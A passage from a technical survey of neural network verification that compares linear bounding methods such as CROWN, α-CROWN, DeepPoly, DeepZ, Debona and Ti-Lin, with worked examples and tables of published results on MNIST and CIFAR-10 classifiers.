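| CIFAR-10, Swish | 3% | 35% | 69 s | 1,077 s |
| CIFAR-10, GELU | 0% | 31% | 1,217 s | 1,163 s |
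| Film reviews, LSTM with sigmoid and tanh | 93% | 91% | 37 s | 1,074 s |

LinSyn gains nothing on the LSTM in the last row. The LSTM's neurons compute products such as σ(x) · tanh(y), whose factors come from different inputs, so splitting the product loses little precision. LinSyn's slowdown ranges from none on the CIFAR-10 GELU network to a factor of 53 on the MNIST Swish network, even though it usually computes each pair of lines in less than a hundredth of a second.

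*Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) relies less on finding one best pair of lines in advance. It describes GELU bounds with three adjustable tangent points, one for the lower line and two for the upper line. On a range where GELU is concave throughout, the chord is the best lower line and any tangent is a valid upper line. Where GELU is convex throughout, the roles swap. Before the tangent points are tuned, these bounds are much tighter than an earlier GELU relaxation by Shi and colleagues.

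*Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) extends adjustable lines to functions with no known simple formulas for them, including activation functions learned during training. The method describes each line by parameters and shifts it into a valid position. A verifier can then tune the slopes to tighten the final bound, as α-CROWN does for ReLUs.

### Max-pooling

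A max-pooling layer divides its inputs into groups and passes on the largest value in each group. Convolutional networks use it to reduce the size of a layer. Each output depends on several inputs, so its linear bounds are planes instead of lines.

For max-pooling, if one input's lower bound is above every other input's upper bound, DeepPoly returns that input exactly. Otherwise, it bounds the output from below by the input with the largest lower bound, and from above by a constant equal to the largest upper bound in the group. The constant removes all dependence on earlier layers, as ReluVal's constant bounds did for ReLUs.

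Brix and Noll's Debona first removes any max-pooling input that another input always exceeds. It treats each remaining input as a weighted sum of ReLU outputs from the layer before. For the upper bound, it multiplies each ReLU output's upper formula by the largest weight that output has in any of the sums, or by 0 if all its weights are negative. For the lower bound, it also uses the upper formula, but multiplies it by the smallest weight, or by 0 if all the weights are positive.

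The rule works only because ReLU outputs are never negative. For max(p, 3p), it gives the upper bound 3p, which is invalid when p is negative. At p = −1, the true maximum is −1 but the bound is −3. Even with a ReLU, the bounds can be loose. If the layer pools ReLU outputs directly, every weight is 1 or 0, so the lower bound is 0 and the upper bound is the sum of the whole group.

Xiao and colleagues looked for the planes that are neuron-wise tightest. Ti-Lin's lower bound is the input whose range has the highest midpoint. Its upper bound usually combines the two inputs with the largest upper ends. When the third-largest number among all the upper and lower ends is one of these two inputs' own lower ends, call that input b and the other a. The upper bound is then

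(u_a − l_b)/(u_a − l_a) · (a − l_a) + b.

At the midpoint of all the ranges, this plane's height is the average of u_a and u_b, while DeepPoly's constant is the larger of the two. Ti-Lin's upper bound is therefore tighter on average by half the difference between u_a and u_b.

For example, let a = 4p and b = q, where p and q are ReLU outputs with ranges [0, 1] and [1, 2]. Then a ranges from 0 to 4 and b from 1 to 2, so max(a, b) ranges from 1 to 4.

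| Rule | Lower bound | Upper bound | Average gap | Output range allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | b | 4 | 2.5 | [1, 4] |
| Debona | 0 | a + b | 3.5 | [0, 6] |
| Ti-Lin | a | 0.75a + b | 1 | [0, 5] |

DeepPoly keeps the exact output range but leaves a wide gap, as it does for the sigmoid. Ti-Lin's planes follow the inputs more closely but allow values that the layer cannot produce.

The published results favour Ti-Lin, though no experiment compares all three rules. Brix and Noll tested Debona on an MNIST network with one pooling layer, allowing each pixel to change by up to 1 on a scale of 0 to 255. Of 1,000 images, Debona proved 147 robust, found adversarial examples for 7 and left 846 undecided. Brix and Noll had no baseline because Neurify cannot handle max-pooling, and they call their bounds "a good first attempt".

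Xiao and colleagues tested Ti-Lin on 13 ReLU networks with max-pooling, using ten images for each network and three ways of measuring distance. In all 39 comparisons, Ti-Lin certified a larger average radius than DeepPoly's rule and an older rule, CNN-Cert, and took about the same time. The largest gains were 43.14% over DeepPoly and 235.54% over CNN-Cert, both on a four-layer CIFAR-10 network with a limit on the total change to all pixels. The paper's abstract gives the CNN-Cert figure as 253.54%, which its tables don't support. When each pixel could change independently, the gain over DeepPoly was smaller, between 8% and 26%.

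## When independent slopes do worse, and how to tune them

For ReLUs, as for sigmoids, the lines that are tightest around one neuron don't always give the tightest bound on the network's output. CROWN, DeepPoly and Debona use a lower slope of 0 or 1, whichever minimises the area between the two lines. Yet DeepZ, which has to use parallel lines, has proved more properties than DeepPoly on some trained networks. A network with two hidden neurons is enough to show how this can happen.

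### A network where parallel lines are exact

Let the input x lie between −1 and 1. The hidden neurons are h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(x + 1), and the output is

y = h₁ − 0.5h₂ + 0.5.

The input to the second neuron, x + 1, is never negative, so h₂ equals x + 1 exactly. The output is then ReLU(x) − 0.5x, which is half the absolute value of x. Its true minimum is 0, at x = 0.

The first neuron is unstable and has a positive coefficient, so the verifier replaces it with its lower line αx:

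y ≥ αx − 0.5x = (α − 0.5)x.

The smallest value of this formula on [−1, 1] is −|α − 0.5|. The parallel slope for this range is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, so Fast-Lin, Neurify and DeepZ get a lower bound of 0, which is exact. CROWN and Debona use slope 1 and DeepPoly uses slope 0, and both slopes give −0.5. The parallel methods can therefore prove that y stays above −0.1, while the other three can't.

The two ends of this range are equally far from zero, so the area rule doesn't determine the slope, but the problem also occurs without a tie. If x ranges over [−1, 1.5], the true minimum is still 0 and the area rule selects slope 1.

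| Lower slope α | Area between the lines | Lower bound on y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.875 | −0.75 |
| 0.5 | 1.5625 | 0 |
| 0.6 (parallel) | 1.5 | −0.1 |
| 1 (smallest area) | 1.25 | −0.5 |

The slope that encloses the smallest area gives a worse bound than the parallel slope. The slope that gives the exact bound encloses a larger area than either.

### Why the area can mislead

No lower line is tightest everywhere, so we need a rule for choosing where it should be tight. The area weights the error equally at every point of the range, but the final bound depends only on the formula's value at its worst input, and the rest of the network helps determine which input that is. Here, the second neuron subtracts 0.5x. A lower line of slope 0.5 cancels this term, leaving a formula that doesn't depend on x. Any other slope leaves a multiple of x, and concretisation then uses the value of x that minimises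 it.

Replacing the weight 0.5 with any number c between 0 and 1, and adjusting the constant to match, gives the output ReLU(x) − cx. On [−1, 1], its true minimum is 0 and its lower bound is −|α − c|. Of the three fixed slopes, 0 gives the best bound when c is below 0.25, 0.5 when c is between 0.25 and 0.75, and 1 when c is above 0.75. The neuron's pre-activation range is [−1, 1] in every case, so a rule that uses only the range gives the same slope for every c.

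### Different slopes for different outputs

The same neuron can need different slopes for different outputs of one network. Suppose the network has a second output,

y′ = h₁ − 0.9h₂ + 0.9 = ReLU(x) − 0.9x.

Its true minimum is also 0, but its lower bound is −|α − 0.9|, so the best slope is now 0.9.

| Lower slope α | Lower bound on y | Lower bound on y′ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.4 |
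| 0.7 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 0.9 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.5 | −0.1 |

Suppose both outputs have to stay above −0.1. The first proof needs a slope between 0.4 and 0.6, and the second needs one above 0.8, so no single slope works for both. But the verifier can use 0.5 in the first proof and 0.9 in the second, because both slopes give valid lower bounds on h₁.

This freedom requires independent bounds. If both lines had slope 0.9, the upper line would have to be 0.9z + 0.9, which is 0.9 above the ReLU at zero. The best upper line is only 0.5 above it there. Parallel-bound methods therefore keep the slope u/(u − l) for every output.

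In a classifier, the margin against each rival class is a separate output, so a ten-class network can have nine sets of slopes. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* defines α-CROWN this way, maximising over the slopes separately for each vector of output weights. The same definition applies to hidden neurons, because each end of a neuron's pre-activation range is a bound that the verifier can tighten with its own slopes.

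### How α-CROWN tunes the slopes

α-CROWN, which Xu and colleagues introduced in November 2020, treats the final lower bound as a function of the slopes and raises it by gradient ascent:

1. Choose starting slopes with a quick rule such as CROWN's.
2. Use the current slopes to compute the pre-activation ranges and the lower bound on the output by back-substitution.
3. Stop if the bound is above zero, because the property is then proved.
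4. Compute the gradient, which gives the change in the bound for a small increase in each slope.
5. Move every slope a small distance in the direction that raises the bound. If a slope goes below 0 or above 1, set it to 0 or 1.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the bound stops improving or the permitted number of steps runs out, and return the best bound found.

(The published formula for the lower bound says to minimise over the slopes, but it should say maximise.)

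Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower line, so every bound computed during optimisation is sound. The verifier can stop after any step, and a poor optimiser can only make the result looser. This is an advantage over methods that have no valid answer until their optimisation finishes.

In the example network, the gradient is the neuron's coefficient times its input at the worst x. With α = 1, the lower bound is 0.5x and the worst input is x = −1, so the gradient is −1. Lowering the slope raises the line at that input and improves the bound. If the slope falls by 0.1 per step, the bound rises from −0.5 to 0 in five steps. If the verifier stopped after two steps, the bound would be −0.3, still worse than with parallel lines. With the best slopes, α-CROWN can't do worse than parallel lines over the same ranges, because u/(u − l) is one of the slopes it can choose.

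The running time depends mainly on the number of steps. Xu and colleagues used 100 for the first bound on a problem. They then used up to 10 for each subproblem in branch and bound, stopping early if the bound became positive or didn't improve. Each step computes a full bound and a gradient, so 100 steps take more than 100 times as long as computing CROWN's bound once. But Xu and colleagues say that on a GPU this can still be ten to a hundred times as fast as solving a linear program.

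### The original results

In 2020, Xu and colleagues tested the method on three CIFAR-10 image classifiers, called Base, Wide and Deep, which have 3,172 to 6,244 ReLUs each. They compared it with BaBSR, a branch-and-bound verifier that bounds each subproblem with a linear program. Each problem had a time limit of one hour. The table gives average times in seconds.

| Method | Base, easy | Base, medium | Base, hard | Wide | Deep |
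|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR | 522 | 1,335 | 2,875 | 3,326 | 2,855 |
| Untuned slopes, subproblems in batches | 587 | 1,470 | 3,014 | 3,457 | 2,999 |
| Tuned slopes, one split at a time | 94 | 362 | 1,384 | 737 | 287 |
| Tuned slopes, subproblems in batches | 12 | 42 | 634 | 375 | 82 |

Processing many subproblems at once on a GPU did not help while the slopes were untuned. The bounds were so loose that splitting hardly improved them, and the method was slightly slower than BaBSR. Tuning the slopes made it 2 to 10 times as fast as BaBSR, and also processing the subproblems in batches raised this to between 4.5 and 44 times.

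On the easy problems, the full method with tuned bounds examined more subproblems than BaBSR, 2,589 on average compared with 585, but it was faster overall because it handled each one almost 200 times as fast. On Deep, the share of problems that timed out fell from 54% to 1.6%. Another GPU method from the same year, based on Lagrangian decomposition, did about as well on the hard Base problems, averaging 628 seconds compared with the full method's 634.

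*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and Xu, 2021) added a second set of tunable numbers for branch and bound. Suppose the verifier is examining the case where a neuron's input x is at least 0, and the final lower bound is the formula x. The minimum of this formula is −1 over the original region [−1, 1], but 0 in this case. β-CROWN subtracts βx for some β ≥ 0, which keeps the bound valid because βx is never negative when x ≥ 0. With β = 1, the formula becomes 0, the exact minimum for this case. The verifier tunes β together with the slopes by gradient ascent.

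This combination became α,β-CROWN, which won the verification competition in 2021.

### Tuned slopes in 2025 and 2026

Recent verifiers apply the same idea to functions other than ReLUs. Li and colleagues use α,β-CROWN to check controllers for physical systems, where the formulas often contain products of two variables. If x and y both lie between 0 and 1, their product is at least 0 and at least x + y − 1. Any weighted average of these two lower bounds is also a lower bound, just as αz is a weighted average of the flat line and the line z, so a verifier can tune the weight the way it tunes α. Li and colleagues also describe using gradients of the bounds to train controllers that are easier to verify.

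*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) studies systems in which a network repeatedly controls a machine whose motion follows nonlinear equations. The method encloses each equation between surfaces made of flat pieces. It then takes a plane with any slopes and shifts it up or down until it bounds the whole surface. Because the shift makes the bound valid whatever the slopes are, gradient methods can tune them without keeping them within a fixed interval such as [0, 1].

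The absolute-value function also has a tunable lower line. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) use the line αz, where α can be any value between −1 and 1. Their verifier chooses its final slopes by another criterion, minimising the volume of the set of inputs that the linear bounds cannot rule out.

SDP-CROWN (2025) keeps α-CROWN's slopes and adds another tunable parameter, λ, for each bound. It handles perturbations measured by Euclidean distance, which confine the inputs to a ball. The parameter λ lets the verifier use the fact that the neurons cannot all reach the ends of their ranges at once.

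### The linear-programming limit

Tuning the slopes can't remove all of the error. A linear program over triangle relaxations has a variable for each neuron's input and output and keeps all three edges of every triangle as constraints. For given pre-activation ranges, no choice of lower slopes can give a tighter bound than this program's optimum, because its constraints already imply every lower bound αz.

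The best slopes reach this optimum. Salman and colleagues showed that choosing lower slopes amounts to choosing values for the variables of the program's dual, a second optimisation problem whose solutions all give lower bounds on the first problem's optimum. They also proved that the dual's best value equals that optimum. Starting from the dual of the exact verification problem doesn't give a tighter bound, because it has the same best value.

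A small example from an appendix by Xu and colleagues shows what the limit means. Two neurons both compute ReLU(x) for x in [−1, 1], and the output is the first minus the second. The output is always 0. Using the lower line for the first neuron and the upper line for the second gives

αx − 0.5(x + 1) = (α − 0.5)x − 0.5.

The best slope is 0.5, which gives a lower bound of −0.5. The linear program gives the same bound. At x = 0, it allows the first neuron to return 0 and the second to return 0.5, because both values lie in the triangle. Each neuron's constraints are as tight as possible, but no constraint requires the two neurons to return the same value.

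Salman and colleagues called this limit the "convex relaxation barrier" and measured it on trained networks. They solved a linear program for each end of every hidden neuron's range, then another for each rival class. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 machines.

The results below are for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Robust error is the share of test images that the network gets wrong for at least one permitted change. A verifier can only give an upper bound on this error because it counts every image it cannot prove robust. The exact solver had an hour per image, and when it ran out of time, the table gives the interval it established.

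| Training | ε | Exact solver | Linear programs | Wong and Kolter's fast bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.03 | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| For Wong and Kolter's bounds | 0.1 | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

On the adversarially trained network, the true error is at most 34.37%, but the best possible triangle bounds can only prove that it is at most 61.59%. Replacing the fast bounds with these optimal ones closes less than half of the remaining gap. On the last network, training made even the fast bounds nearly exact.

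Salman and colleagues also searched for the largest ε they could certify on ten MNIST images. For networks trained normally or adversarially, this ε was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the smallest change an attack used to fool the network.

### Re-optimising the earlier ranges

α-CROWN can still beat many linear programs in practice. A linear program needs fixed pre-activation ranges, because treating l and u as variables would make its constraints nonlinear. α-CROWN recomputes the ranges whenever its slopes change, so tuning can shrink the triangles themselves.

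Adding a layer to the first example shows the difference. Let z be the output h₁ − 0.5h₂ + 0.5, whose true range is 0 to 0.5. The new layer computes r₁ = ReLU(z) and r₂ = ReLU(z + 1), and the final output is r₂ − r₁ − 1. Since z is never negative, this output is always 0.

CROWN's slope of 1 gives z the range [−0.5, 0.5], so r₁ counts as unstable and needs the upper line 0.5z + 0.25. The value z + 1 is always positive, so the relaxation of r₂ is exact. The final output is then at least 0.5z − 0.25.

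| Slopes that the verifier tunes | Range of z | Lower bound on the output |
|---|---|---|
| None | [−0.5, 0.5] | −0.5 |
| Those for the output only | [−0.5, 0.5] | −0.25 |
| Those for the output and for the range of z | [0, 0.5] | 0 |

The value in the middle row is also the optimum of the linear program built on CROWN's ranges. Tuning the slope used for the range of z proves that r₁ is stable, which removes the remaining error.

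Xu and colleagues observed the same pattern in an experiment with 200 steps of tuning. A linear program built on the initial ranges gave a much tighter bound than untuned slopes, but α-CROWN's bound quickly became tighter still as the ranges improved. A new linear program built on the improved ranges then gave a slightly tighter bound than α-CROWN, as expected, since gradient ascent doesn't always find the best slopes.

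α-CROWN without splitting can't get past the barrier that Salman and colleagues measured, however well it tunes the slopes and even if it re-optimises the ranges. They had already used linear programs to tighten every range, layer by layer. Tuned slopes can't give a narrower range than a linear program built on the same earlier ranges, and the triangle for a narrow range lies inside the triangle for a wider one.

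### Relaxing neurons jointly

To get past that limit, a verifier needs information that separate triangles leave out. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) still relaxes one ReLU at a time, but it bounds the ReLU's output in terms of all the values that go into its weighted sum, while the triangle uses only the sum.

Their formula gives a better result on DeepPoly's example network, where x₅ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and x₆ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The usual upper line for x₅ is 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 1. Their relaxation replaces it with two upper bounds, x₁ + 1 and x₂ + 1, whose average is the usual line. For x₆, the two upper bounds are x₁ + 1 and 1 − x₂. Combining the bounds that contain x₂ gives

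x₇ = x₅ + x₆ ≤ (x₂ + 1) + (1 − x₂) = 2.

This is the true maximum. With the usual upper lines, the bound was 3 for every choice of lower slope.

A neuron with many inputs can have exponentially many such upper bounds. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues avoid listing them all by finding the tightest one at a given point, which takes time proportional to the number of inputs. They built a linear-programming method and a faster back-substitution method on this relaxation. In their tests, even the faster method verified more than the best possible triangle-based method could.

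Multi-neuron relaxations instead constrain several ReLU outputs jointly. In the same network, a joint constraint on x₅ + x₆ can remove the excess of 1 that the separate upper lines leave. In the example with two identical neurons, a joint constraint can require their difference to be nonnegative, which makes the bound exact.

The difficulty is the number of possible constraints. Shmuel and Katz consider sums and differences of neurons in a group, which gives 4 combinations for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four. They therefore choose only two or three neurons in the whole network, using a score adapted from the rules branch-and-bound verifiers use to decide where to split. For each combination, the verifier looks for the tightest valid constant, partly by checking each chosen neuron's active and inactive cases separately. A linear program then uses the new constraints to tighten the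 ranges of other neurons.

They added this step to the verifier Marabou and tested it on 344 robustness questions about small MNIST networks with several kinds of activation function. Each question had a time limit of almost four hours.

| Method for the initial bounds | Questions solved | Average time per solved question |
|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 202 | 751 s |
| Joint constraints on two or three neurons | 301 | 619 s |
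| Joint constraints on nearly all neurons | 94 | 4,622 s |

Constraining a few neurons worked much better than constraining nearly all of them, which usually took too long. On one network, however, constraining nearly all neurons solved all 36 questions, compared with 29 when only a few were constrained. The averages are only a rough guide to speed because they cover different sets of questions. The baseline was DeepPoly, not α-CROWN, so the experiment doesn't show how much joint constraints add once a verifier has tuned its slopes.

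*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* does make that comparison, for perturbations measured by Euclidean distance. It shows that α-CROWN's best slopes give exact bounds on a weighted sum of a ReLU layer's outputs if the layer's inputs can take any combination of values within their ranges. The loss comes from allowing every combination. If the true values form a ball in n dimensions, the corners of the box around it are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or ten times as far for 100 neurons.

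The paper's method avoids the box and tunes the bounds for a whole layer together, which can change the upper slope as well as the lower one. The line through both ends of a ReLU's graph is the best upper bound when the verifier uses only that neuron's range, but a different slope can be better when it also uses information about which combinations of values are possible.

The paper tests five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks whose training did not limit how quickly their outputs can change. Without branch and bound, the new method proved robustness for 37.5% to 90.5% of images, while α-CROWN proved it for 0% to 5%. The new method averaged 4 to 25 seconds per image, compared with about 2.4 seconds for α-CROWN. β-CROWN, which adds branch and bound to α-CROWN, proved robustness for only 2.5% to 29.5% of images and averaged more than 100 seconds per image.

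## What the measured comparisons show

Three papers published between 2018 and 2020 each compared a method with independent bounds to an older one with parallel bounds: CROWN with Fast-Lin, DeepPoly with DeepZ, and Debona with Neurify. Independent bounds usually did better, but the gain varied greatly with the network and the measure. All six methods choose their slopes by a fixed rule. Tuned slopes have since become widespread, so these results don't show what a current verifier can prove.

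The papers also use different measures, so a 20% gain in one is not equivalent to a 20% gain in another. The CROWN paper reports the largest radius it could certify, and the DeepPoly paper reports the share of images proved robust at a given ε. Debona is a complete verifier with a time limit, so its paper reports how many images it settled and how much searching that took.

### CROWN and Fast-Lin

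Zhang and colleagues reused the trained ReLU networks, 100 test images and randomly chosen wrong classes from the Fast-Lin paper. For each correctly classified image, they searched for the largest radius within which a method could prove that the network would not switch to the chosen wrong class. They limited the matrix routines to one thread to make the timing fair. The table gives averages for the two networks in the main part of their paper, both with 1,024 neurons per layer.

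| Network | Distance measured by | Fast-Lin radius | CROWN radius | Gain | Fast-Lin time | CROWN time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 layers | Total change | 1.576 | 1.882 | 19% | 1.80 s | 3.54 s |
| MNIST, 4 layers | Euclidean distance | 0.189 | 0.228 | 21% | 1.78 s | 3.79 s |
| MNIST, 4 layers | Largest change to a pixel | 0.00823 | 0.00997 | 21% | 1.53 s | 3.57 s |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers | Total change | 0.865 | 1.091 | 26% | 13.21 s | 22.43 s |
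| CIFAR-10, 7 layers | Euclidean distance | 0.0594 | 0.0750 | 26% | 12.57 s | 21.82 s |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers | Largest change to a pixel | 0.00134 | 0.00169 | 26% | 8.98 s | 16.66 s |

The gain is almost the same for all three distances and depends little on which wrong class is used. For Euclidean distance on the MNIST network, it was 20% against the second most likely class and 22% against the least likely one.

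The paper says computation time increased "by less than 2X". That is true for the CIFAR-10 network, but on MNIST two of the three times more than doubled. The largest increase was from 1.53 to 3.57 seconds, a factor of 2.3.

This is the cleanest of the three comparisons. Fast-Lin is CROWN with the lower slope set equal to the upper one, and both methods were tested on the same networks, images and target classes, so the difference in radius comes from the choice of lower slope.

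CROWN's certified radius is 21% larger than Fast-Lin's, but most of the uncertainty remains. On the MNIST network, attacks changed the network's answer to the chosen class at an average Euclidean distance of 1.89. The smallest distance that can change the answer this way lies between the certified radius and the attack distance. Fast-Lin's radius is 10% of the attack distance and CROWN's is 12%.

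### DeepPoly and DeepZ

In the DeepPoly paper, published in January 2019, Singh and colleagues used the first 100 test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. They dropped the images that a network misclassified and counted how many of the rest each verifier could prove robust. Their results for DeepZ also apply to Fast-Lin on fully connected ReLU networks, where the two methods are equally precise.

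The table shows their results for fully connected networks at particular values of ε. Every pixel could change independently by up to ε.

| Network | Hidden layers | Neurons | ε | Proved by DeepZ | Proved by DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ReLU | 9 | 1,810 | 0.01 | 46% | 69% |
| MNIST, ReLU | 4 | 4,106 | 0.01 | 58% | 79% |
| MNIST, sigmoid | 6 | 3,010 | 0.03 | 23% | 80% |
| MNIST, tanh | 6 | 3,010 | 0.015 | 1% | 94% |
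| CIFAR-10, ReLU | 6 | 610 | 0.001 | 42% | 65% |
| CIFAR-10, ReLU | 9 | 1,810 | 0.001 | 33% | 53% |
| CIFAR-10, ReLU | 7 | 7,178 | 0.001 | 64% | 84% |

On the ReLU networks, DeepPoly proved robustness for an additional 20 to 23% of the images. Singh and colleagues also counted unstable neurons in two of their MNIST networks and found fewer with DeepPoly at every ε, which is consistent with how errors compound from layer to layer.

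The gains on the sigmoid and tanh networks are much larger, although DeepPoly and DeepZ use identical lines for any neuron whose range contains zero. The difference must therefore start at neurons whose ranges exclude zero, where DeepPoly can use a chord for one of its lines. Tighter bounds there narrow the ranges in later layers, so more of those ranges may also exclude zero. DeepZ's slope is a poor choice even among parallel lines, so the results don't show that independent slopes are always necessary for such networks.

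The pattern is less clear on convolutional networks. Some of these were trained with DiffAI, a 2018 method by Mirman and colleagues that uses zonotopes to make networks easier to certify. The next table gives the results for the larger DiffAI networks. ConvBig has 34,688 neurons for MNIST and 62,464 for CIFAR-10, and ConvSuper has 88,500.

| Network | ε | Proved by DeepZ | Proved by DeepPoly | DeepZ time | DeepPoly time |
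|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST ConvBig | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 5 s | 50 s |
| MNIST ConvBig | 0.2 | 79% | 78% | 7 s | 61 s |
| MNIST ConvBig | 0.3 | 37% | 43% | 17 s | 88 s |
| MNIST ConvSuper | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 133 s | 400 s |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | 0.006 | 50% | 52% | 39 s | 322 s |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | 0.008 | 33% | 40% | 46 s | 331 s |

At ε = 0.1, DeepZ verified as many images as DeepPoly on ConvBig in a tenth of the time. At ε = 0.2, it verified slightly more, but the test used at most 100 images, so one percentage point is a single image.

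A smaller DiffAI network for MNIST shows the same pattern. DeepZ proved slightly more than DeepPoly for every ε up to 0.10, but at 0.12 it proved 53% and DeepPoly 70%. On the CIFAR-10 version, DeepZ proved slightly more at 0.008 and less at 0.012. The cases where DeepZ proved more contradict the paper's statement that DeepPoly is "always more precise" than the other tools on its benchmarks. They can occur because a lower line with the smallest area can still give a worse final bound than a parallel one.

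DeepPoly was faster than DeepZ on fully connected networks, by up to 4 times on MNIST and up to 7 times on CIFAR-10. DeepZ was faster on convolutional networks, which Singh and colleagues attribute to zonotopes making better use of the many zero weights.

### Debona and Neurify

Brix and Noll tested Neurify, Debona 1.0 and Debona 1.1 in 2020. Debona 1.0 reimplements part of Neurify with the same parallel bounds, but removes some bugs and makes fuller use of the processor. Debona 1.1 adds the decoupled bounds. Comparing the two versions of Debona therefore shows the effect of the decoupled bounds, while comparing Debona 1.1 with Neurify also includes the effect of better code.

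Each program ran on 1,000 MNIST test images with a limit of one hour per image. Each pixel could change by up to 10, on a scale of 0 to 255, for the fully connected networks and by up to 5 for the convolutional network. None of the networks had been trained to resist attacks. In the table, "2 × 24" means two hidden layers of 24 neurons. The output range is the average distance between the upper and lower bounds of an output before any splitting.

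| Hidden layers | Output range, 1.0 | Output range, 1.1 | Proved robust, 1.0 | Proved robust, 1.1 | Counterexamples, 1.0 | Counterexamples, 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 24 | 21.6 | 19.1 | 227 | 227 | 773 | 773 |
| 2 × 50 | 40.5 | 34.0 | 250 | 264 | 677 | 675 |
| 2 × 512 | 227.6 | 171.5 | 17 | 59 | 252 | 224 |
| 3 × 24 | 12.5 | 11.0 | 391 | 391 | 608 | 608 |
| 3 × 50 | 22.4 | 17.9 | 268 | 301 | 562 | 559 |
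| 5 × 24 | 24.5 | 21.9 | 260 | 270 | 690 | 691 |
| Convolutional | 21.5 | 14.6 | 674 | 865 | 37 | 37 |

The output ranges are the best measure of the bounds alone, because they don't depend on the code's speed or the time limit. Neurify and Debona 1.0 produce identical ranges. Decoupled bounds narrowed the ranges on every network, by 11% to 32%.

The narrowing was largest on the convolutional network, where the number of proofs rose from 674 to 865. Most of these problems needed little splitting, so the initial bounds largely decided the outcome. On the smallest networks, the extra precision did not change the number of proofs because Debona 1.0 had already settled all or nearly all of the images.

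On the 2 × 512 network, Debona 1.1 proved robustness for 42 more images than Debona 1.0 but found counterexamples for 28 fewer. It therefore decided only 14 more of the 1,000 images, leaving 717 undecided. Brix and Noll explain that the new bounds change the order in which the program searches. A counterexample that the program used to reach early may now not be found within the hour.

### How much of Debona's speed came from the bounds

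The Debona paper's abstract reports a reduction in running time of up to 94%, which comes from comparing Debona 1.1 with Neurify on the 2 × 512 network. The table shows the two changes separately, with each percentage relative to the previous version.

| Hidden layers | Neurify | Debona 1.0 | Debona 1.1 | Saved by new code | Saved by new bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 24 | 4.3 s | 1.1 s | 0.9 s | 74% | 18% |
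| 2 × 50 | 83.8 s | 31.1 s | 13.1 s | 63% | 58% |
| 2 × 512 | 6.9 s | 3.1 s | 0.4 s | 55% | 87% |
| 3 × 24 | 16.5 s | 5.0 s | 3.8 s | 70% | 24% |
| 3 × 50 | 134.5 s | 75.0 s | 29.6 s | 44% | 61% |
| 5 × 24 | 91.1 s | 75.6 s | 42.8 s | 17% | 43% |
| Convolutional | 2.8 s | 5.9 s | 5.2 s | −111% | 12% |

On the 2 × 24 and 3 × 24 networks, most of the speed-up came from the new code. On the 2 × 512 network, the new code made the program about twice as fast, and the new bounds sped it up by a further factor of about eight. Debona is slower than Neurify on the convolutional network because it does more preprocessing.

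The new bounds save time by reducing the number of subproblems. On the 2 × 50 network, the average number fell from 2,728 to 1,198, while the time per subproblem stayed at about 11 milliseconds. The time per subproblem also changed by less than 10% on the 2 × 24, 3 × 24, 3 × 50 and 5 × 24 networks. So tracing paths back to the inputs adds little to the time per subproblem on networks this small.

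These averages include only images that all three programs settled. On the 2 × 512 network, Neurify settled 264 of the 1,000 images, so the 94% applies to at most about a quarter of them, probably the easier ones. Brix and Noll also give averages over all the images that each program settled, which are 6.2 seconds for Neurify, 24.7 for Debona 1.0 and 67.7 for Debona 1.1. Debona looks slower by this measure because its average includes hard images that Neurify did not settle. Neither average counts the images that timed out, which were the majority on this network.

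### Whether depth increases the gain

Brix and Noll expect loose bounds to be a particular problem in very deep networks. Salman and colleagues expect the same for both very deep and recurrent networks. Zhang and colleagues say that CROWN's advantage over Fast-Lin is greater on larger and deeper networks.

In the main CROWN results, the gain rises from about 21% with four layers to 26% with seven, but the seven-layer network also classifies a different set of images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth. The paper's appendix provides a better test, with networks that differ in depth but share a dataset and layer size. The table gives radii in Euclidean distance against a random wrong class.

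| Network | Fast-Lin radius | CROWN radius | Gain | Distance at which an attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 | 0.633 | 0.685 | 8.2% | 1.88 |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 1,024 | 0.439 | 0.508 | 15.8% | 2.04 |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 | 0.189 | 0.228 | 20.8% | 1.89 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers of 2,048 | 0.0765 | 0.0953 | 24.5% | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers of 2,048 | 0.0413 | 0.0525 | 27.0% | 0.76 |

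On MNIST, the relative gain from independent bounds more than doubles between two and four layers. The gains are nearly the same when measured by the total change to all pixels, at 7.6%, 15.5% and 19.4%. On CIFAR-10, one more layer raises the gain by a smaller amount. The gain therefore increases with depth on these networks.

The absolute gain over Fast-Lin does not grow steadily with depth. CROWN adds 2.8% of the attack distance to Fast-Lin's radius with two layers, 3.4% with three and 2.1% with four. Both methods become much looser as layers are added, and CROWN's radius falls from 36% of the attack distance with two layers to 12% with four. Independent bounds reduce this loss of precision only slightly.

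CROWN's extra running time also grows with the number of layers. CROWN took about as long as Fast-Lin with two layers, 1.8 times as long with three, and 2.1 times as long with four.

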